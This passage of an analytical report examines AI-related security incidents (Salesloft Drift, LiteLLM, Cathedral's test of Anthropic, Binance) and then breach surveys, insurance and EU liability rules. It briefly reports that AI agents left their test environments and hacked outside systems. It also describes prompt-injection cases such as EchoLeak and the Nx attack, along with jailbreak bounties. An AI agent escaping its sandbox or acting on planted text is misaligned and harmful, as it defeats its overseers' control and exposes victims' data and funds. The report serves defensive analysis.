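### Salesloft Drift, an attack that did harm

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, a large provider of sales software. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the keys its customers used for this connection, called OAuth tokens.

Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its account on GitHub, where its programmers store code, between March and June 2025. It did not explain how they got in, so the first weak point is unknown. The attackers then reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. That step exploited other software, and it was worthwhile because so many customers' tokens were stored in one place.

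From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy customers' Salesforce records. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations and described a program that automated the theft from each one. A company whose token was stolen did not necessarily lose anything valuable. Google found no flaw in Salesforce, whose software accepted the tokens because they were valid and did not detect that attackers were using them. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that the attackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

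*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attackers searched the stolen records for credentials to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. A customer database shouldn't contain any, but people paste them into support messages. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text. People were therefore the weak point, because the credentials they shared could turn a theft of sales records into break-ins elsewhere.

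According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft disclosed a "security issue" on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It did not mention the stolen tokens, which Google reported six days later. Salesloft may not have known the full extent of the breach at the time, but a vendor also has an incentive to admit as little as possible while customers are deciding whether to leave. A customer that took the first notice for routine maintenance would have had no reason to replace the passwords in its support messages.

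The chatbot's language model played no known part in the attack. An ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce would have exposed the same records. The case still belongs to the attack surface of AI-enabled systems, because AI assistants need connections to other systems to be useful, and someone has to store the credentials for those connections. A simple defence worked for the identity company Okta, which reported that attackers tried to access its records with a stolen token but failed because it accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

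### The LiteLLM package, an attack that did harm

LiteLLM's entries in CISA's catalogue concern programming errors, but in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the gateway package under its real name.

The attackers had first tampered with another product, Trivy, a free scanner that programmers use to look for security flaws. LiteLLM's automatic build system ran Trivy, and LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the tampered scanner had given the attackers the credentials for publishing new versions on PyPI. The weak point was other software, in this case a security tool with access to secrets it did not need.

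The harmful versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March. They collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them and sent these to the attackers. In one version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Many developers and build systems install the newest version of a package automatically, so the harmful versions could be installed without anyone making a new mistake. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, later confirmed that the compromise had affected it.

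A bug made the malicious code keep starting new copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed, and the engineer traced the crash to the package. PyPI removed both versions within hours. If the attackers had tested their program better, it might have gone on stealing secrets for weeks.

This incident did not involve the model either. Waiting a week before installing new versions would have kept the malicious ones out, though it would also delay genuine security fixes by a week. As with other shared defences, few of the thousands of companies that depend on this free package pay to protect it.

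### Cathedral and Anthropic, a flaw shown by researchers

Cathedral is a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies. In October 2026, it reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for what they find.

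The fullest account is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral's agents found a flaw in that software, which was connected to Anthropic's systems, and the flaw exposed meeting notes, salaries, job offers and chats about advanced AI models.

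Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also disabled the commercial product until the vendor confirmed a fix.

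The two companies disagree about what the test meant and how Cathedral carried it out. Cathedral described a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences of important technology companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

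Both companies have an interest in their own version of events, because Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and took a position between the two. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside applications cause this kind of risk almost everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

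The 12-hour figure may cover only the successful search, after days of failed attempts on other targets. Nobody has reported how long human testers would have needed to find the same flaw, so the case shows that agents can do this work but not how much faster they are. The label is also a little uncertain, because if Cathedral went beyond what the programme allowed, part of its test was an intrusion, even though nobody has reported any misuse of the data.

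### The OpenAI engineer, an alleged attempted attack

On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported the arrest that month and said OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. No court has established that an attack took place, and no motive has been publicly confirmed.

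If the accusation is true, the entry point was a room and the weak point was a person the company had already let in. None of the model defences or software checks discussed so far would have helped. Executives' conversations could reveal research plans or security arrangements that an outsider might otherwise have to piece together from stolen files. OpenAI could search meeting rooms and limit who may enter them, but it would still have to trust its engineers with a great deal to run a research company.

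Incidents can also start with an AI developer, without any attacker. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked outside systems.

### Binance, an attack that did harm

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its first account on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Three engineers matter in it: one who deployed software for the team that runs Binance's wallets, a colleague who wrote wallet software, and a third looking for a new job.

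1. In June, the deployment engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a free program that installs other software on Macs. The weak point was a person, helped by a search engine that sold the top position to a fake. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the colleagues were, and Binance could not undo that.
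2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted the job-hunter through a real recruitment site. After interviews with people from a company that did not exist, the job-hunter downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The weak point was a person.
3. The test contained malicious code that ran during installation. It replaced part of a genuine programming tool and escaped the computer's security software. The weak point was other software.
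4. On 20 October, the attackers used the job-hunter's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of the two wallet engineers. The weak point was the AI tool, but Binance has not disclosed whether the attackers fooled its model or simply used its permissions.
5. The deployment engineer's computer held a token for installing programs on Binance's servers. The weak point was other software, because the token alone was enough for an intruder to do so.
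6. On 29 October, the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to install a program, and attacked the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. Again the weak point was other software, since this service accepted orders that no human at Binance had meant to give.

Within four minutes, 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five wallets. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story, reports that thefts were still continuing almost four hours after the first, while Binance was trying to lock its systems. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about 2.85 billion dollars, or 45 percent of the stolen funds. No bank can reverse such transfers, but exchanges and the companies behind some currencies can freeze the funds they receive. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

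Binance also reported that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each threat was one attempted attack and the successful theft was the only other attempt, Binance stopped 98 percent of the attempts and still lost billions. This calculation is crude because Binance has not explained what it counts as a threat and cannot count the ones it missed.

Employees' reluctance to report a suspicious job interview may have helped the attackers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, says a job interview was chosen as bait because an employee who becomes suspicious afterwards can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports,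 and that programmers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards.

The other incentive was the rush to adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that Binance's co-CEO Yi He announced stricter limits on employees' access to sensitive information on 28 November, after some permissions had loosened during the year's AI push. This looks like the pressure to automate early that economic theory predicts. But Yi He did not connect the looser permissions to the theft, and they may have applied to different systems.

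The first infection also involved AI, but AI did not cause it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, reports that the deployment engineer had wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The story's headline blames "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain descriptions), but an engineer searching for a photo editor could have clicked on the same kind of advertisement.

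### Was the hijacked tool the only novelty?

Segal argues that the attackers' methods were otherwise old: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he told The Jerusalem Post. In his view, the new element was that the victim had AI. He considers the Binance incident the first large one in the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

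The first half of this argument holds up fairly well. LiteLLM and Salesloft Drift also fell to stolen credentials and excessive trust in other companies' software. But an attack that doesn't require a model may still be easier with one. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying after the theft that AI makes hacking "so much easier now". Neither the experts' belief nor Zhao's remark is evidence about this attack, and Binance's account as reported does not establish that the thieves used AI of their own. The Cathedral case gives better reason to worry about attackers' AI, because agents found the way in, through a weak point in ordinary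 business software.

The claim that Binance came first is weaker. EchoLeak had raised the same question in 2025, although researchers had only demonstrated the flaw. In August of that year, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Their code used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. The attack did harm through the victims' own AI, though it involved nothing like Binance's losses.

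Salesloft Drift may also be a precedent, depending on what happened at Binance on 20 October. If the internal tool could run commands on colleagues' computers and the attackers used it from a computer they controlled, they exploited the tool's permissions, much as the 2025 attackers exploited Drift's tokens. A conventional remote management program would have worked just as well for them. If they instead planted text that made a colleague's agent install something, Binance would be by far the most expensive known case of prompt injection. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, which fits the misuse of permissions slightly better, but a careful company would do the same after prompt injection.

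A victim's AI can also contribute to a theft without an attacker tampering with it. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a machine-written summary, the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw, which thieves used to steal more than 100 million dollars. The AI did not create the flaw, and human reviewers might have missed it too. Still, the theft is a publicly documented case of harm involving a victim's use of AI, and it happened about three months before the Binance theft.

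So Segal's point should be narrowed to say that the Binance theft is the largest known in which attackers used the victim's own AI tool along the way. Even without knowing what the tool did, the wholesaler can learn that a purchasing assistant with access to both the clerk's and the administrator's computers gives an intruder on one a route to the other.

### Comparing the cases

The model was clearly at fault in only one of these six cases, EchoLeak, and possibly in a second, the Binance theft. But the six cases are a poor guide to how often models are to blame, because they became public only when the sums were enormous, the companies were well known or, with LiteLLM, a computer crashed. Suppose victims notice half of all thefts with stolen keys but only one in 100 thefts through planted text, because the assistant's answer looks normal. If both kinds were equally common, the public record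 would contain 50 thefts with stolen keys for each theft through planted text.

Victims also choose what to disclose. Salesloft left the stolen tokens out of its first notice, and Binance described its recruitment scam in much more detail than its AI tool. Lawyers and investigators may have good reasons for leaving details out, but the omissions affect some weak points more than others. A company can describe a criminal's deception without embarrassment, but if it describes its own careless permissions, it may help a customer sue.

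Investigators reconstruct the attackers' steps from whatever traces the attackers left, and published accounts of the same incident differ. Muncaster quotes Binance as placing the job-hunter's second interview in a chat app, and Landymore describes it as a text conversation, while Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. The difference matters to anyone hoping to detect fake recruiters by their faces, which requires video.

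These gaps affect the counts more than they affect the case for the cheapest remedies. Okta's address restriction worked against a real attempt. Similar limits on what a connected tool or token can reach could have broken the attack chain in EchoLeak and probably reduced the damage in the Cathedral and Binance cases, whatever role the model played. Such limits would not have stopped a recording device in a conference room.

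| Case | Kind of report | Model | Other software | People | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Flaw shown by researchers | Followed planted text, which a filter had missed | Mixed strangers' mail with internal files and let data out | No mistake needed | Broad default settings make a product more useful |
| Salesloft Drift | Attack that did harm | No known part | Stolen tokens gave access to customers' records | Pasted secrets into support messages | A vendor may lose customers by disclosing a theft early |
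| LiteLLM package | Attack that did harm | No part | A tampered scanner apparently exposed publishing credentials | Set systems to install new versions at once | Many users depend on free software that few pay to protect |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Flaw shown by researchers, with the rules in dispute | No known fault in Anthropic's models | A flaw in a vendor's product led to internal data | Managed outside vendors too loosely, in Stamos's view | None established |
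| OpenAI engineer | Alleged attempted attack, with a plea of not guilty | No part | No known part | An employee with legitimate access, if the accusation is true | Unknown |
| Binance | Attack that did harm | Unknown, because the AI tool's role is unclear | Missed malware and an overly powerful token | Installed a tampered program and a fake coding test | Job-hunters have a reason to stay quiet, and the AI push loosened some permissions |

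## Surveys, loss figures, insurance and liability

Six incidents can show how attacks unfold, but not how often they happen or what they usually cost. Surveys and insurance claims cover hundreds or thousands of organisations, though in much less detail. They also partly test the economic prediction that people who make security decisions often leave others to pay when security fails.

### What practitioners report

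For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Most were in fields that take security seriously, such as finance and health care, but 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools. All but two had built their systems with ready-made toolkits or platforms, so they depended on other companies' software. They worried most about poisoned training data.

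*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Companies that had experienced threats or expected to become targets had put more defences in place. Practitioners' views of the threat also depended on what they already knew about machine-learning security, so a survey of their concerns partly measures that knowledge. "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy" (Mink et al., 2023) interviewed 21 practitioners and found that companies often gave model builders little reason to work on defences and rewarded them for other goals.

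More recent surveys give very different figures for how many companies have suffered an attack. In a 2025 survey of about 250 IT leaders for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, 74 percent said they had definitely had an AI breach in the previous year. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the figure at 13 percent, even though all 600 organisations in its sample had suffered a data breach of some kind.

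Wording probably explains much of this gap. IBM counted security incidents on an AI model or application that led to a breach. Someone asked only about an "AI breach" might also count an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot, or a criminal who used AI to write a phishing e-mail. HiddenLayer also reported that 45 percent of companies had kept an AI incident quiet to protect their reputation. If that is roughly right, public incident collections miss many cases.

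### How many breaches involve AI or a person's action

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the interviews for IBM's yearly study of data breaches, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 21 percent of them, or about 126, had a breach of AI systems. The study sampled only organisations that had a breach, so it doesn't show how common breaches of AI systems are among all companies.

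IBM's samples are not random and it recruits different organisations each year, so the rise from 13 to 21 percent may partly reflect who took part, even though it would be too large to put down to chance in two random samples of this size. In 2025, another 8 percent were unsure whether their breach involved AI, so the true share could already have been 21 percent. Some of the increase may also come from companies getting better at recognising these incidents.

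The causes were mostly outside the model. According to IBM (2026), the two most common were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27 percent each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92 percent of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This agrees with the scans and the incident reports, though victims can identify a missing login much more easily than a planted sentence.

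The figures for individual attack types are based on very few cases. In the 2025 edition, 17 percent of the organisations with an AI breach, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, was reported by 24 percent. That is surprisingly high for such a specialised attack, and some respondents may have chosen it for any leak that involved a model. IBM's 2026 averages of $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion probably also come from small groups, in which one very expensive breach can shift the average.

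Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, bases its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) on incident records rather than interviews with victims. Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers, send Verizon anonymous records, which it codes in a common format. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. A person's action, such as falling for a phishing e-mail, played a part in 62 percent of them, and a third party, such as a software vendor, in 48 percent. At least 10 percent of breaches therefore involved both.

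These shares come from a much larger collection than IBM's, but it still includes only what the contributors happened to see. Verizon's margins of error cover chance variation and can't correct for breaches that no contributor investigated. Verizon's main findings cover AI as a tool for attackers and as a place where employees leak data, but don't give the share of breaches in which an AI system was the target.

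### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

"Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that shadow AI tripled in a year to 45 percent of employees. In the study's summary, however, the 45 percent are employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", so much of the increase from 15 percent could come from employers buying AI tools for their staff.

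A better sign of unapproved use is that 67 percent of users reached AI services through non-company accounts. If the same rate holds among regular users, about 30 percent of employees regularly use AI at work through such an account. Some employers allow private accounts, so some of this use may be approved. Verizon also looked at software that watches for sensitive data leaving a company, and found that employees submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data.

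The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken company rules with it, for instance by uploading sensitive information to a free public tool.

IBM asked organisations whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. The share answering yes rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in 2026. Baker Donelson reports that these incidents cost more, "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million", but the second number is the 2025 figure for shadow AI incidents. The 2026 average for all breaches was $4.99 million, which makes the difference about $400,000.

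IBM's 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report gives two figures for the added cost of shadow AI. Breaches that involved it cost about 200,000 dollars more than the average breach. Breaches at organisations with a lot of shadow AI cost 670,000 dollars more than at those with little or none. The larger figure compares two groups of organisations that may also differ in size, industry and how careful they are in general, so banning the tools would not necessarily save 670,000 dollars.

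### What a breach costs

| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Interviews with 602 breached organisations worldwide, 2025–26 | Average of 4.99 million dollars |
| Verizon, with insurers | 38,181 US insurance claims with a recorded loss, 2019–2025 | Median of 83,000 dollars |
| Chubb | US claims by companies with at least 1 billion dollars in revenue, 2025 | Average of about 4.4 million dollars |

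IBM's figure is 60 times the one in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), but both can be right because IBM reports an average and Verizon a median. A few enormous losses raise an average sharply but hardly affect a median, which is the middle value. Verizon confirms that its own average would be in the millions, but doesn't publish the number, to keep language models from spreading it.

The two studies also count different things. Ponemon's interviewers ask managers to estimate the costs of detecting the breach, notifying those affected, responding afterwards and losing business. Managers mark each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact amount. For the 2025 edition, IBM left out breaches with fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records, which removes the small incidents that make up much of an insurer's work. IBM's total includes lost customers and damage to reputation,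 which are the hardest costs to estimate.

Insurance claims record money an insurer has paid or expects to pay, and Verizon adds the part the policyholder bears. Verizon calls the results a floor, because policies have limits and don't cover every kind of loss. However, it leaves out about 31,500 claims with no payment, where the loss was usually smaller than the policyholder's own share. If all of those losses were below 83,000 dollars, then 73 percent of all claims were below that amount.

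The most useful figure for the wholesaler is the median loss in claims for fraud in which someone impersonates a supplier and changes the bank account on an invoice. It stayed around 55,000 dollars from 2019 to 2024. The thief can take only what the redirected invoices are worth, so a payment limit restricts the damage whether a clerk or an AI agent is deceived.

IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches in 2026 was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attacker used AI, and that these breaches cost 6 million dollars on average. If they made up a quarter of all breaches, the others averaged about 4.65 million, a difference of 1.35 million. The difference is usually given as a million dollars because AI-enabled breaches are compared with the overall average, which includes them.

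Neither number measures what AI itself adds. Attackers using AI struck banks and energy companies most often, and the average breach in financial services cost 6.3 million dollars, so the victims' industry could explain much of the difference. IBM also claims that companies using AI for security saved almost 2 million dollars per breach, but those companies probably had better security in other ways, which could explain much of the saving. IBM sells such tools, so it has a reason to publicise this comparison. The 2025 edition does state that its sampling was unscientific, that nobody should calculate margins of error from it, and that organisations with mature security programmes were probably over-represented.

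### What flaws and stolen access sell for

The prices developers pay outsiders for reports of flaws, through bug bounty programmes, give indirect evidence of how hard attacks are. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward to 100,000 dollars for exceptional findings. That May, Anthropic offered up to 25,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards on many forbidden questions. In October 2025, Google announced rewards of up to 30,000 dollars for attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions, but excluded attacks that only make a model produce forbidden text. The same month, Apple offered 2 million dollars for the most serious attacks on its devices, of the kind spyware companies use.

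Individual successful attacks on a model are much cheaper. In the 2025 competition that Zou and colleagues describe, the prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack. Reliable methods are scarcer. In a public test of Anthropic's jailbreak filters in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got through every level. Those four shared $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

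Ordinary jailbreaks seem plentiful, while methods that work repeatedly against a strong defence take a lot of labour. A low bounty doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless, because the flaw may just be hard to sell. A sentence planted to manipulate an AI system is hard to sell to a criminal because the buyer could resell it or find another, whereas an attack on a phone can stay secret and useful for months.

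Stolen access to AI services is cheap. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described thieves who use stolen cloud passwords to run language models at the victim's expense. It estimated that a victim could lose more than 46,000 dollars a day if the thieves used an account to its limits. Sellers charged customers about 30 dollars a month, so a thief with 100 subscribers would earn 3,000 dollars a month, while the victim could lose far more.

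Such a low price suggests that stolen keys were easy to find. Buyers also pay little for a key that its owner may cancel at any time, and they can run free models on their own computers instead. These prices are one or two years old, and models have since become much more capable, so access to the best ones may now sell for more.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers calculate the expected cost of a policy by multiplying claim frequency by severity. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. If one policy in 100 leads to a claim each year and the average claim costs 200,000 dollars, the insurer needs 2,000 dollars per policy each year to cover claims, before expenses and profit. Severity can change quickly. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim by large US companies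 rose from 2.2 to 4.4 million dollars in 2025 and was 586 percent higher than in 2021.

Insurers know little about how often AI agents cause losses or how large those losses are. Suppose an insurer has covered 3,000 purchasing agents for a year without a single claim for prompt injection. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as one claim per 1,000 agents a year. If the average loss is 500,000 dollars, the fair annual premium per agent could be anywhere from almost nothing to 500 dollars. This calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which they aren't if many policyholders use the same model.

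In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

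Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to policies from January 2026. The broadest removes a company's general liability cover for injuries, property damage and offences such as libel that arise from generative AI. The exclusions don't change separate cyber policies, which most AI security losses would fall under.

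Other insurers have moved the opposite way. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition began adding wording to its policies confirming that they cover security failures caused by AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling insurance, backed by Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI that performs badly. Explicit wording matters because older policies may not clearly cover losses involving AI. Payment fraud cover commonly requires that a criminal deceived an employee. If the criminal instead deceives the wholesaler's AI purchasing assistant, and no employee sees the invoice, the wholesaler and its insurer could easily end up in court over whether the policy applies.

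Insurers would need to know which model each customer uses, what its agents can do without approval and how many other customers share the same provider to price the risk. Claims records would also need a field for whether an AI system followed planted text. The categories in Verizon's study are ransomware, e-mail fraud and supply-chain incidents, so a false invoice paid by an agent would look much like one paid by a person. With better data, an insurer could charge customers less if their agents had low payment limits.

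### Who pays at present

The figures only partly support the claim that those who decide on security don't bear the cost when it fails. Companies lose a lot of their own money in breaches. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts detection and lost business at 63 percent of IBM's average breach cost, or about 3.18 million dollars. Part of that sum is business lost when customers left, so companies do face market penalties for some failures.

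Losses to customers and suppliers enter these totals only when the company compensates them or pays a fine, which seems to be rare. Verizon found liability costs in 6.4 percent of claims, with a median of 22,000 dollars, and fines or penalties in fewer than 50 claims. Lawsuits can take years, so the cost of recent claims will probably rise. These figures fit the theory that outsiders bear losses without compensation, but they also fit the possibility that most breaches do outsiders little harm. None of these studies measured outsiders' losses.

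Companies can also pass the costs they do bear on to customers. In IBM's 2025 study, 45 percent of breached organisations said they had raised prices because of the breach, down from 63 percent the year before. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that customers pay for some failures they could not have prevented.

The claim is strongest for model developers. None of these figures shows a developer paying for a deployer's loss, and contracts for AI services commonly cap the developer's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. The claim is weakest for deployers that lose their own money, as the wholesaler did.

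### Rules that move the cost

The guidance on AI agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, divides its advice by who can act on it. The part on design is mainly for developers, the part on training and testing for developers and vendors, and the parts on deployment and operation for vendors and operators, such as the wholesaler. Under the guidance, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where a human can intervene. Operators should expand an agent's permissions gradually and keep it from writing to its own logs.

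The agencies also warn that responsibility can become hard to trace when several agents work in a chain. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the records and a third sends the money, fragmented logs may make it impossible to establish which one caused a mistake. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. The wholesaler can do that for its own staff, but an internal policy doesn't bind the company that made the model. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again asks for actions that people can audit and, where necessary, reverse.

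The guidance is voluntary, but it may gain legal effect later if a court or regulator uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts growing pressure to comply and recommends that companies keep records of how they reduced their risks.

Three European Union laws go further:

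| Law | Who has duties | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm | Adequate security for the model and its hardware, and reports of serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly providers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit decisions | Protection against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and similar attacks | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
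| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of software and connected devices | Secure design, free security updates and reports of exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Compensation for people harmed by defective products | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

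The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act try to prevent harm, and companies that don't comply can be fined. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now send a first warning within 24 hours. This makes it harder for a company to describe a theft only as a "security issue", as Salesloft did. But the Act mostly excludes services that run entirely online, and many AI agents are sold that way. It also forbids products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading could rule out any agent that is open to prompt injection. Since nobody can make an agent fully resistant, regulators will have to decide which weaknesses are acceptable.

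The Product Liability Directive shifts costs most directly. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. When the technology is very complex, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A developer can be liable for failing to supply security updates, and the fact that a criminal carried out the attack doesn't reduce what it owes the victim. It may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection after years of published attacks.

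However, the directive protects only private individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. Someone whose home assistant deletes family photos because of a planted web page might have a claim, but the wholesaler would have none for a false invoice. The AI Act doesn't class the wholesaler's purchasing assistant as a high-risk use either, so contracts still largely determine who pays for its ordinary business losses.

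### The burden on small developers

The main objection to such duties is that they cost small companies proportionally more. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for checking it. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality-management system at 193,000 to 330,000 euros. A large manufacturer usually has one already, but a start-up with a million euros in annual revenue could spend a fifth to a third of it on setting one up. Strict rules could therefore reduce the number of suppliers and make more companies depend on the same few models.

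Small manufacturers don't face fines for missing the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline, and free software developed outside any business is exempt from both that Act and the Product Liability Directive. EU countries can also let small software makers sign contracts in which a larger manufacturer that builds in their code gives up its right to recover compensation from them. The larger manufacturer then has a reason to check the code before using it.

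But a developer's size is a poor guide to how much damage its software can do, as the tampered versions of LiteLLM showed. Exempting free software from liability avoids bankrupting people who give it away, but leaves the companies that use it to pay for securing it. Small businesses are also among the victims. In Verizon's insurance data, the worst 2.5 percent of losses exceeded 7 percent of annual revenue at companies with less than 25 million dollars in revenue, while the equivalent threshold at larger companies was at most 2 percent.
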